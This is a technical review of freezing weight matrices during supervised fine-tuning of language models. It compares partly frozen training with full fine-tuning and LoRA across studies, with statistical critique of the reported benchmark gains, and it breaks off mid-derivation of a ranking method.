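# Freezing Layers During Supervised Fine-Tuning: Effects on Alignment and General Capability

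## What freezing layers means and what it is compared with

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model on prompts paired with the answers it should give. This turns a model that continues text into an assistant that answers requests. In full fine-tuning, every weight (every adjustable number in the network) may change. Freezing keeps chosen weights at their starting values throughout training. Engineers first froze weights to save memory and time. More recently, some researchers have reported that a partly frozen model converses as well as a fully fine-tuned one, or slightly better, and does no worse on general tests. Such a claim is hard to judge without knowing what "layer" means in it and what the researchers measured.

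### Blocks, matrices and single weights

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block, an output matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

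Each block makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and the second from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. In a block of the Llama type, seven weight matrices do nearly all of this. Attention has four: query ($W_q$) and key ($W_k$), which together determine how much each earlier token counts, value ($W_v$), which determines what information passes along, and output ($W_o$). The feed-forward network has three, named gate, up and down, and for a normalised input $x$ it adds

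$$W_{down}\big(\phi(W_{gate}\,x)\odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

to the stream, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Llama 2-7B, which turns up in many of the experiments, has 32 blocks and therefore 224 such matrices.

A frozen block's weights stay fixed during training, but the block still runs and adds its output to the residual stream. If training changes the blocks below it, its input changes, and so does its output.

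Researchers freeze units of different sizes. Lee, Tang and Lin (2019), in *What Would Elsa Do?*, froze whole blocks, counting from the bottom of the network. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, use "layer" for a single weight matrix, so their method may train a block's query matrix and freeze its value matrix. Other methods select individual weights. BitFit, an older one, trains only the bias terms, the constants that some networks add after a matrix multiplication. "A quarter of the layers frozen" can thus mean 8 blocks of Llama 2-7B or 56 matrices spread across all 32 blocks. The share of weights frozen also depends on which matrices are chosen, because an attention matrix in that model holds about 17 million weights and a feed-forward matrix about 45 million. Freezing 56 matrices could therefore freeze from about 15% to 39% of the weights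 in the blocks.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Both full and partly frozen training pursue the same objective. For a prompt $x$ with the desired answer $y$, training raises the probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer so far:

$$\max_{\theta}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Full fine-tuning searches over all of $\theta$. Freezing restricts the search to a subset of the weights.

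A second point of comparison is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ fixed and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times k$, where the rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the pretrained model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and rank 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

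"Frozen" is ambiguous with LoRA, which keeps all the original weights fixed but adds trained updates to some of the matrices. In experiments that combine LoRA with freezing, a matrix counts as frozen when it receives no update. By that definition, the first LoRA experiments already involved freezing, because Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices and left the feed-forward ones alone, for simplicity and to save parameters. This was probably not the best choice. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, attention-only LoRA does worse than LoRA on all matrices even with little data, whereas LoRA in general matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction sets.

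*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with markedly different structures, even when their scores are equal. Freezing layers that improves results with LoRA may therefore not produce the same gain in full fine-tuning, so reports of a gain should state which method was the baseline.

### What "alignment" stands for

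Most papers on freezing use "alignment" to mean conversational quality, or how well the model answers open requests. Elsewhere in AI safety, people more often associate the word with refusal, a trained tendency to decline harmful requests. The same training can improve one and weaken the other. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on LIMA, a set of 1,000 exemplary answers. The share of its replies to factual questions that were both true and informative rose from 0.34 to 0.42. Its harmfulness score on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, also rose, from 3.84 to 4.63, compared with 1.00 for Meta's own chat version of the model. Style alone can have this effect. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 assistant on instructions written in a particular style improved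 its answers to requests in that style and made it more vulnerable to harmful requests phrased the same way.

Five tests recur in the experiments, and none of them measures refusals.

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Four-option exam questions in 57 subjects | Share correct |
| HellaSwag | Picking the most plausible of four endings to a short everyday description | Share correct |
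| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems with several steps | Share of final answers correct |
| Vicuna prompts | 80 open requests, one turn each | Grade from another model |
| MT-Bench | 80 open requests, each with a follow-up | Grade from 1 to 10 from another model |

Shi and colleagues use MMLU and HellaSwag to measure language understanding, and the Vicuna prompts and MT-Bench, judged by GPT-4o, to measure conversational ability. MMLU and HellaSwag usually test general capability, meaning performance that the fine-tuning data does not target. GSM8K tests general capability only if the fine-tuning data contains no mathematics. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, found that mathematical training sets raised GSM8K scores in particular, and in such a run a higher score is the intended effect of the training.

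A grade from a model is weaker evidence than a count of correct answers, but it still has some value. In *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 and crowd workers judged which of two answers was better. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time.

### Freezing before chat models

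In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) fine-tuned a three-layer recurrent network, a design older than the transformer. They trained the last layer for one pass over the data, then the last two, and so on until they were training every layer. They called this gradual unfreezing and intended it to prevent catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities through training on new data. On its own it had little effect, lowering validation error on film reviews from 6.87% to 6.37% and leaving it unchanged on their two other datasets. The best overall results came when they added learning rates that differed by layer and over time. When they trained all layers at once, error reached its minimum early and then rose. They attributed this to overfitting and the loss of pretrained knowledge, but did not separate the two.

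Lee and colleagues asked how much of a transformer needs fine-tuning. They took BERT and RoBERTa, models of 12 or 24 blocks that classify text rather than converse, froze the embeddings and the first $N$ blocks, and trained the rest. Training about a quarter of the blocks was enough to reach 90% of the quality of full fine-tuning on most tasks, though that is a generous threshold. With nine of BERT's twelve blocks frozen, accuracy on a large test of logical inference fell from 84.2% to 82.0%. The score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell further, from 58.3 to 47.5, but Lee and colleagues excluded that task as an outlier when applying the 90% threshold. On one task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the 24-block models did slightly better with 12 to 16 blocks frozen. This is an early version of the claim that freezing can help, but it concerns only the task being trained.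 Lee and colleagues did not test the models' other abilities, which there was little reason to do for a classifier.

### The style hypothesis

The case for freezing layers in chat models rests on what Zhou and colleagues named the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model's knowledge and abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They argued for this after fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples in the style of a helpful assistant, 750 selected from community forums and similar sources and 250 written or adapted by the team. Human judges rated the model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and generally preferred them to those of a model trained on 52 times as many examples. The model was weaker at refusals. Its training data included 13 examples with some degree of malice or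 toxicity, and it answered safely on only 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a chat model write answers and checked how the untuned model would have ranked each token. The chat model's token was the untuned model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The rest were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", which structure an answer, set its tone or begin a refusal. But the untuned model was always given the chat model's text up to that point, and matching the next word of an answer that has begun well is much easier than beginning the answer.

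If SFT changes so little, it seems to follow that few weights need to change and the rest can be frozen. Newer studies give some support to the premise that SFT changes little. In the experiments in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (August 2026), a few stylistic tokens were enough to push an untuned model into the narrow range of outputs typical of a tuned one. Harada and colleagues' results are more mixed. In their controlled comparison, the carefully chosen LIMA examples brought no substantial gain over ordinary instruction data, which is evidence against the special value of those examples. But increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 20,000 also changed the models only slightly, as one would expect if the hypothesis were true.

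Chen and colleagues tested effectively the most extreme freeze possible, freezing every block of Llama 2 and training only the output matrix to imitate the chat version. The harmful answers disappeared. The 7B model's GSM8K score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat model. In one problem, a customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The untuned model adds the three prices and answers $203. The model with the trained output matrix sets out the right steps and gets $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The chat model gives the correct total, $694.

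Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, think the output matrix is the wrong place to look for superficiality. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that performance when it can use the model:

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

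No one can compute this exactly, but any program that works gives an upper bound. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 to 72.2% on GSM8K, where the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Gaining the last few points can take a far larger program. The score of the smaller SmolLM3 levelled off only at programs of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. Critics of the hypothesis had objected that a few examples do not bring a model to its best performance, and these figures support that narrower point.

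The hypothesis looks sound, then, as a claim about how little information it takes to get most of the benefit, but it is much weaker as an argument for freezing layers. One kind of short program in this study stores a few compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, which can change every weight in the network. So a change that takes little information to specify may still be spread across many layers. Even if training a few matrices were enough, the hypothesis gives no way to identify which ones.

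### Two meanings of importance

To choose, researchers rank layers by importance, a word with two meanings in this literature. Write $\theta_0$ for the pretrained weights, $\Delta$ for the whole change that fine-tuning makes, and $\Delta_i$ for the part of it in layer $i$. With $L$ for the model's error, one can define

$$I_{new}(i)=L_{new}(\theta_0+\Delta-\Delta_i)-L_{new}(\theta_0+\Delta)$$

$$I_{old}(i)=L_{old}(\theta_0+\Delta_i)-L_{old}(\theta_0)$$

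The importance of layer $i$ can be measured in two ways. Its importance for the new data is how much worse the model fits the fine-tuning examples if we undo the change in that layer. Its importance for old abilities is how much that change damages what the model could already do. A high value of the first is a reason to train the layer and a high value of the second is a reason to freeze it, so the two rankings conflict when a layer scores high on both.

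The final blocks may be such a case. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that SFT changes these blocks the most, but they attribute forgetting to them and got better results by training the middle of the network. The size of a change is a poor measure of either kind of importance. Harada and colleagues also found the largest changes near the top, but the changes associated with better scores were in the middle.

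Shi and colleagues use a learned mask to rank matrices by how much their changes help fit the fine-tuning examples, then freeze the lowest quarter. They compute the ranking from those examples alone, so it contains no information about damage to old abilities. Any improvement on MMLU from this freezing therefore needs a separate explanation.

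## How partly frozen training compares with full fine-tuning

Some researchers claim that partly frozen training matches full fine-tuning, others that it performs better, and others that it uses fewer resources with a small loss of quality. Evidence for one claim may offer little support for the others. Two models with nearly equal scores may differ in ways that a short test cannot detect, and a higher score may be due to chance in a single run. Most of the evidence on chat models comes from Shi and colleagues, who froze the matrices that their method ranked lowest, and from a second group that froze half of the matrices at random.

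### Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B and 13B), Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets: the 1,000 LIMA examples, No Robots (10,000 instructions with answers written by people) and Alpaca-GPT4 (52,000 answers written by GPT-4). In each comparison, they trained a model once with every matrix free to change and once with about 25% frozen. They did this for both full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 32. They learned the ranking for each model on No Robots and reused it on the other two datasets.

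The search for strong baselines covered five learning rates and several training lengths. The frozen runs used the baseline's settings. This slightly favours the baseline, since a partly frozen model may do best at a different learning rate.

The paper has two versions, which report different grades for conversation. GPT-4 graded the answers in the October 2024 version, and GPT-4o graded them in the April 2025 revision. The results below are for Llama 2-7B trained on No Robots, with the Vicuna grades taken from the first version.

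| Training | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench (GPT-4) | MT-Bench (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 45.72 | 57.69 | 6.00 | 3.93 | 4.18 |
| Full fine-tuning, a quarter frozen | 45.98 | 57.87 | 5.90 | 4.21 | 4.37 |
| LoRA | 44.58 | 59.46 | 6.23 | 4.70 | 4.02 |
| LoRA, a quarter frozen | 45.78 | 59.65 | 6.30 | 4.93 | 4.33 |

Freezing raised both MMLU and MT-Bench in all six of the revision's comparisons on No Robots, which cover both training methods and both judges. The MT-Bench gains ranged from 0.11 to 0.31 points. Mistral-7B gained less from freezing than Llama 2-7B did with LoRA. In the first version, Mistral-7B's MMLU score rose from 61.05 to 61.75 with full fine-tuning and from 61.95 to 62.14 with LoRA, while its HellaSwag score fell by 0.05 and 0.10 points respectively.

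The two MT-Bench columns also show roughly how reliable these grades are. Ordinary LoRA scored 0.77 points higher than ordinary full fine-tuning when GPT-4 was the judge, but 0.16 points lower when GPT-4o was. The MMLU scores did not change between the versions, so the models were presumably the same, and only the grading, or perhaps the set of answers, differed. The gap between the two standard methods therefore shifted by 0.93 points, about three times the largest gain from freezing. Freezing improved scores under both judges, which counts in its favour, but the gain shrank from 0.28 to 0.19 with full fine-tuning and grew from 0.23 to 0.31 with LoRA. Another table in the revision puts the gain at 0.17 rather than 0.31 for what appears to be the same LoRA setting.

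### How much could be chance

MMLU has 14,042 questions. Suppose that one model is right and the other wrong on a share $d$ of them. If neither model is really better, each of these disputed questions is equally likely to favour either one. With $n$ questions in all, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is then about

$$SE\approx\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{14{,}042}}\approx 0.0027$$

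when $d$ is 10%, or 0.27 percentage points. Shi and colleagues do not report how often their models disagreed. If the share were 20%, the standard error would be 0.38 points.

By this measure, the 0.26-point gain with full fine-tuning on Llama 2-7B is consistent with chance. Of some 1,400 questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, the frozen model got about 720 right and the other model about 684. The LoRA gain of 1.20 points is more than four standard errors, so luck in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Of the two Mistral gains, 0.70 points is about two and a half standard errors and 0.19 is less than one.

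The same arithmetic reasonably supports the claim that the two methods perform equally well. Two standard errors on either side of the 0.26-point gain give a range from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 0.8. Freezing a quarter of the matrices therefore did no important damage to that model's MMLU score, though it may not have improved it.

MT-Bench is much less precise because it has only 80 questions. Suppose the difference between two models' grades has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across questions, which is plausible on a scale of 1 to 10. The standard error of the average difference is then $1.5/\sqrt{80}$, or about 0.17. The reported gains of 0.11 to 0.31 are between about 0.7 and 1.8 standard errors, so none of them would be convincing alone.

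Six rises out of six are more persuasive than any single one. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, all six would be rises once in 64 tries. But the comparisons share test questions and training data, and runs on the same model share a ranking, so a chance effect that favours one frozen run may favour several. The standard errors also both leave out variation in the training itself. Rerunning the same recipe with the examples in another order produces a slightly different model, and one score per setting isn't enough to measure that difference. *What Should We Freeze?* (September 2026) uses a stricter standard, accepting a difference only if it exceeds both a fixed minimum and twice the paired standard error. Of the four MMLU gains on Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, two would exceed twice the paired standard error at 10% disagreement.

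### Other training sets and a larger model

The first version of the paper has 14 comparisons across the three training sets, including two with Llama 2-13B. MT-Bench scores rose in all 14, by 0.2 points on average. MMLU scores rose in 13 and fell by 0.04 points in the other, for an average gain of about 0.55 points across all 14. Vicuna grades rose in 12. HellaSwag scores rose in eight and fell in six, as one would expect if freezing had no effect on them.

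The HellaSwag results make it hard to say that freezing protects general capability. When layers were frozen in the 13B model trained on LIMA, MMLU rose from 53.85 to 54.33 but HellaSwag fell from 63.08 to 62.04. HellaSwag has about 10,000 questions, so if the two runs disagree on 10% of them, the fall is more than three standard errors. The MMLU rise is less than two standard errors under the same assumption. The 7B model scored 62.06 on HellaSwag after full fine-tuning on LIMA, but only 54.52 after LoRA training with a high learning rate and 20 passes over the data. Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter of layers in the LoRA run recovered almost none of that difference, with a score of 54.55.

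Some of the larger gains come from weak baselines. On Alpaca-GPT4, full fine-tuning of Llama 2-7B scored only 4.62 on the Vicuna prompts, against 6.91 for LoRA, and freezing raised the score to 5.03. Shi and colleagues had trained this baseline for half an epoch at a learning rate of 0.000002, the shortest length and lowest rate in their search. This was the best setting they found, so a better one may lie outside the range they searched, and the low score suggests that something had gone wrong with the baseline. Freezing improved the MT-Bench score by 0.45 points, its second-largest gain in the 14 comparisons, but the frozen model was still poor, scoring 4.01 against 4.21 for ordinary LoRA.

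The tables also list identical scores for Mistral-7B with LoRA and freezing after training on No Robots and after training on Alpaca-GPT4 (62.14 on MMLU and 62.80 on HellaSwag). This could be a coincidence, but a copying error is more likely. Such an error would affect one of the 14 comparisons and would not change the general pattern.

More importantly, Shi and colleagues do not report scores for the untuned models. MMLU is 44.58 after LoRA and 45.78 after LoRA with freezing, but without the starting score, readers cannot tell whether freezing prevented a loss or added something. Shi and colleagues say that they do not expect alignment to improve MMLU or HellaSwag much and that the aim is to keep what the model already knows, but readers cannot tell from the tables how much it kept.

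### Whether it matters which quarter

To test whether the ranking contributed anything, Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2-7B on No Robots with LoRA and froze the same number of matrices, chosen in other ways. Two runs froze randomly chosen sets (each is called a random-freeze control), one froze the first matrices in the network, and one froze the last. These are the grades from the first version, with GPT-4 as judge.

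| Frozen matrices | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.58 | 59.46 | 6.23 | 4.70 |
| Random, first draw | 44.23 | 59.71 | 6.08 | 4.60 |
| Random, second draw | 43.98 | 59.11 | 6.10 | 4.68 |
| First in the network | 44.02 | 59.32 | 6.13 | 4.59 |
| Last in the network | 44.61 | 59.21 | 6.20 | 4.63 |
| Lowest-ranked | 45.78 | 59.65 | 6.30 | 4.93 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that selecting the frozen matrices at random or by position does not work. The four arbitrary choices did not improve on LoRA, but they did little harm, changing MMLU by between −0.60 and +0.03 points and MT-Bench by between −0.11 and −0.02. Someone who only wants to match LoRA could apparently freeze almost any quarter of the matrices, but the ranking matters for the stronger claim that freezing beats LoRA.

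The table is the paper's best evidence for that claim. The four arbitrary runs lie within 0.63 points of each other on MMLU and within 0.09 on MT-Bench, and the ranked run is well above all of them on both. But there are only two random draws, so a learned selection no better than random would still come first of the three one time in three. Reducing that chance to one in 20 would take 19 random draws. The controls also cover only LoRA on one model and one training set, in the setting where freezing produced its largest MMLU gain.

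Four more runs give a rough idea of the noise. Each trained Mistral-7B on LIMA, with the frozen matrices chosen from rankings learned on LIMA, No Robots or Alpaca-GPT4, or from the matrices that all three ranked low. The rankings largely agreed, so the four runs trained nearly the same parts of the model. Their scores still ranged from 5.21 to 5.44 on MT-Bench and from 61.23 to 61.82 on MMLU. Small changes to the recipe can thus shift MT-Bench by 0.2, which is also the average gain from freezing. All four runs beat ordinary LoRA, which scored 4.88 on MT-Bench and 60.83 on MMLU, but they were all compared with the same LoRA run. If that run scored low by chance, it would have inflated the apparent gain in all four comparisons.

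Freezing one type of matrix did not help. In a preliminary experiment on LIMA, also with LoRA, Shi and colleagues trained only the feed-forward matrices of Llama 2-7B and froze attention. The model scored 3.92 on MT-Bench, compared with 3.98 when they trained both. When they trained only attention, it scored 3.82, and its MMLU score fell from 43.18 to 42.03.

They also compared freezing with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that gives some matrices a higher rank than others during training. On the 7B models, AdaLoRA had a higher MMLU score than partly frozen LoRA in four of six comparisons, but a lower MT-Bench grade in all six. So a good MMLU score after fine-tuning does not require freezing, and it may only mean that the training changed the model less. A higher MMLU score together with better conversation is the more interesting result, so it matters that the conversational grades are weak evidence.

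### Training only the top 10 to 30 percent

Freezing a quarter of the matrices saves little. Shi and colleagues also tried freezing most of Mistral-7B's matrices, training only the highest-ranked 10, 20 or 30% on No Robots with LoRA.

| Matrices trained | MMLU | HellaSwag | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62.09 | 61.94 | 6.49 | 5.08 |
| 20% | 61.83 | 62.16 | 6.60 | 5.23 |
| 30% | 61.89 | 62.79 | 6.71 | 5.37 |
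| All | 61.95 | 62.90 | 6.77 | 5.35 |

At 30%, every score is close to that of ordinary LoRA. At 10%, MMLU holds up but the other three scores fall, MT-Bench by 0.27 points and HellaSwag by nearly a point. Shi and colleagues call this a slight drop, yet they describe a 0.23-point MT-Bench gain from ranked freezing on Llama 2-7B, under the same judge, as a substantial improvement. The two differences are similar in size and should be given the same weight. HellaSwag and both conversational grades rise at each step from 10 to 30%, and this regular pattern is more convincing than a single gap of the same size. These runs support the claim that the method trains a model with fewer resources at a small loss in performance, and at 30% perhaps with no loss.

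Partial freezing saves a moderate amount of memory. With two examples per batch and at most 1,024 tokens each, training 30% of the matrices with LoRA instead of all of them reduced memory use by 22%, from 32,988 to 25,614 MiB. With QLoRA, which stores the frozen original weights in compressed form, the reduction was 30%, from 26,032 to 18,142 MiB. QLoRA on all matrices needed almost as little memory as partly frozen LoRA, and it doesn't require ranking the matrices.

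Shi and colleagues also report that QLoRA keeps its quality when they train only 30 to 75% of the matrices, but the first version of their paper does not establish this because its QLoRA table probably contains the wrong results. The table is described as covering Llama 2-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, but its scores for the baselines and the runs with a quarter frozen are identical to those given elsewhere for ordinary LoRA on Llama 2-13B. One of these, an MMLU score of 53.85, fits the 13B model and is far above any MMLU score for Llama 2-7B in the paper's other tables.

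To make the ranking, the method first trains LoRA on all the matrices for at least a quarter of a normal run, then takes about 11 more minutes to learn the mask. Anyone without enough memory to train all the matrices has to get the ranking from someone else who used the same model. The method produces a net saving only when the ranking is reused for several training runs.

### Freezing a random half

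Half Fine-Tuning, the method in *HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), chooses half of the weights in the blocks at random, rather than by ranking, and freezes them. The rest are trained in the ordinary way, without LoRA. In every block, the method freezes two of the four attention matrices. The three feed-forward matrices do not divide evenly, so half of the blocks, picked at random, keep two of them frozen and the remaining blocks keep only one frozen. The small normalisation weights are treated the same way. The embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors at the input, and the output matrix always stay trainable.

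The idea came from an experiment without any training, in which Hui and colleagues took Meta's chat version of Llama 2-7B and reset half of its block weights to their pretrained values. The average on six general tests, including MMLU, GSM8K and programming problems, fell only from 37.6 to 36.2. The average on three sets of factual questions rose from 5.7 to 13.7, compared with 22.9 for the pretrained model. Since undoing half of the changes lowered the general average so little, they reasoned that training might not need to make those changes in the first place.

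They then trained Llama 2 for two passes on Tülu V2, a large mixture of public instruction data. Unlike Shi and colleagues, they report the models' scores before this training. The last column, AlpacaEval 2.0, shows the percentage of open-ended requests on which a model judge preferred the tested model's answer over GPT-4's.

| Model | Six general tests | Three factual tests | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
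| 7B, untuned | 34.4 | 22.9 | |
| 7B, full fine-tuning | 41.0 | 14.7 | 6.96 |
| 7B, random half frozen | 42.9 | 18.1 | 5.59 |
| 13B, untuned | 45.0 | 15.7 | |
| 13B, full fine-tuning | 47.2 | 4.9 | 8.32 |
| 13B, random half frozen | 50.1 | 7.8 | 10.43 |

The partly frozen models did better than the fully fine-tuned ones on the general tests at both sizes. On MMLU, the largest of these tests, they scored 2.3 points higher at 7B and 3.9 higher at 13B, many times the standard error calculated above. At 13B, the untuned model scored 52.2, the fully fine-tuned model 50.6, and the Half Fine-Tuning model 54.5. These gains are larger than any that Shi and colleagues report for MMLU.

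The averages need more careful interpretation, since almost half of the 1.9-point gain at 7B comes from one test, GSM8K, where the score rose from 25.0 to 30.5. All the GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that Hui and colleagues used 200 problems instead of the whole test. The gain would then be 11 problems. If one model was right and the other wrong on a quarter of the 200, the standard error of the gain would be 3.5 points. The programming score at 7B fell from 36.9 to 34.6.

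Conversation scores improved at 13B and worsened at 7B. AlpacaEval has 805 requests, so the differences amount to about 17 requests in one direction and 11 in the other. Hui and colleagues take the reversal as a sign that the method has more potential in larger models. But two sizes with one run each are weak evidence for a trend, and the results are equally consistent with no effect on conversation.

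The factual tests are hard to interpret because they require an exact match with a reference answer and give the model no examples to imitate. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can therefore know the answer and still fail. On TriviaQA, one of the three sets, the pretrained 7B model scored 40.2 and Meta's chat version scored 3.3. Chat training is unlikely to have erased more than nine tenths of what the model knew. The untuned 13B model also scored lower than the untuned 7B on all three sets, which also suggests that something besides knowledge affects the scores. The results therefore don't show whether freezing preserves knowledge or the habit of giving short answers.

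The advantage is not stable either. In another run at 7B, Hui and colleagues trained about 39% of the block weights instead of half, with the rest of the recipe unchanged. The factual average was 14.8, almost the same as full fine-tuning (14.7) and well below the main run (18.1). TriviaQA alone fell from 32.8 to 24.0. If the method works by leaving more of the network untouched, this run should have kept more knowledge. The gain on the general tests also shrank, to 0.8 points. Across their wider series of runs with different proportions, factual scores tended to fall as the trained share grew, so this may be one unlucky run, but the main result also comes from a single run.

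Freezing the embeddings and the output matrix as well lowered the factual average to 13.7, while the general average stayed at 42.7. Hui and colleagues suspect that these two parts store much of the network's factual knowledge and so would need training, which is why the method leaves them unfrozen.

The case for Half Fine-Tuning is stronger when a model learns several tasks in succession. On TRACE, a series of eight training sets, Hui and colleagues drew a new random half before each task. Let $S_{t,i}$ be the score on task $i$ after training on task $t$. After $T$ tasks, they measure overall performance and the effect on earlier tasks by

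$$OP=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}S_{T,i},\qquad BWT=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}(S_{T,i}-S_{i,i})$$

With the 7B chat model, overall performance was 45.7 for full fine-tuning and 51.3 for Half Fine-Tuning. Later training lowered scores on earlier tasks by 10.2 points with full fine-tuning and 5.6 with Half Fine-Tuning. At 13B, overall performance was 49.0 and 52.0, and the drops on earlier tasks were 9.4 and 8.5 points. When the team mixed a tenth of the old data into each new task, the 7B model did about equally well with either method, at 54.3 and 54.1. Repeating old examples was therefore more effective than freezing, but it is only possible where those examples are still available.

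All three ways of choosing which half of the network to freeze beat full fine-tuning on TRACE, but their scores differed. A draw balanced within each block scored 51.3, compared with 47.9 for freezing every other block and 46.9 for choosing matrices at random from the whole network.

Freezing at random did not help in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but these differ from Hui and colleagues' in too many respects for the results to contradict each other. Shi and colleagues froze a quarter without balancing the random draw within blocks, used LoRA and trained on 10,000 examples. Hui and colleagues froze half and trained the remaining weights directly on a much larger mixture. LoRA already restricts how each matrix can change, so removing some of its updates may bring no further benefit, whereas full fine-tuning may have more room to do harm. Shi and colleagues did not test random choices with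 full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether their ranking would do better there than a balanced random draw.

Half Fine-Tuning requires no preparation, and it reduced training time by 31.5% in Hui and colleagues' measurements. They took a learning rate from earlier work and used it for both methods, so full fine-tuning at a lower rate might have matched the gains in quality, though it would not have saved the time. They published a peer-reviewed version at ACL, a major conference on language processing, in July 2025.

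On balance, the results suggest that partly frozen training does better than full fine-tuning on general tests at two model sizes, though each result comes from a single draw. For conversation, they suggest at most that the two methods do equally well. The claim that partial freezing takes less computation is the safest, because a partly frozen model has fewer gradients to compute regardless of its scores.

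### Newer models

Llama 2 and Mistral-7B date from 2023, and newer models are pretrained for much longer. The studies from 2025 and 2026 test related ideas on some of these newer models but do not repeat either experiment. *What Should We Freeze?* uses a version of Half Fine-Tuning restricted to the feed-forward matrices as a control, but it teaches the model invented facts rather than how to converse.

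Most of the newer studies apply LoRA to selected whole blocks and compare the result with LoRA on all blocks. *Aletheia* (2026) reports training 15 to 28% faster with half of the blocks selected. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) found either a small drop or an improvement on mathematics and programming. Zhao and colleagues train the middle blocks, and the largest gain they report over standard LoRA is 10.2%, on GSM8K with OLMo2-7B.

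Freezing blocks can also give much worse results than training every block, even when the trained blocks are chosen clearly better than at random. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) trained 12 of 36 blocks on Chinese instructions and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Training the selected blocks gave a perplexity 25%, or 4.10 points, lower than training randomly chosen ones, which implies about 12.3 against 16.4. Training all 36 blocks gave 5.75.

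Outside chat, partly frozen training has sometimes beaten full fine-tuning. *FARM* (2026) describes a search model for automation rules that found the right components among its top five results 85% of the time with its lower 12 blocks frozen, and 83% with full fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Parameters Are Created Equal*, trained models on several tasks, froze the regions most important to earlier tasks, and report better results than ordinary multi-task and multi-stage fine-tuning. They chose what to freeze by its importance for old abilities, whereas Shi and colleagues chose by importance for the new data.

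## Ranking weight matrices with a learned mask

Shi and colleagues call their ranking method ILA, short for identifying the important layers for LLM alignment. After a model has been fine-tuned with every matrix trainable, ILA measures each matrix's importance for the new data by scoring its share of the update.

### From a finished update to a ranking

ILA begins by training LoRA on every matrix until the loss is stable. Shi and colleagues define this as the point after which the average loss on the training data changes by less than a small amount $\varepsilon$ from one step to the next:

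$$\big|\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_{t+1})]-\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)]\big|<\varepsilon$$

Let $\Delta_i$ be the update that matrix $i$ has received by then. The ideal next step would be to find the limited set of updates that keeps the loss lowest when all the others are undone. With $\gamma_i=1$ for an update that stays and $\gamma_i=0$ for one that goes, the problem is

$$\min_{\gamma}\;L(\theta_0+\gamma\odot\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\gamma\|<H$$

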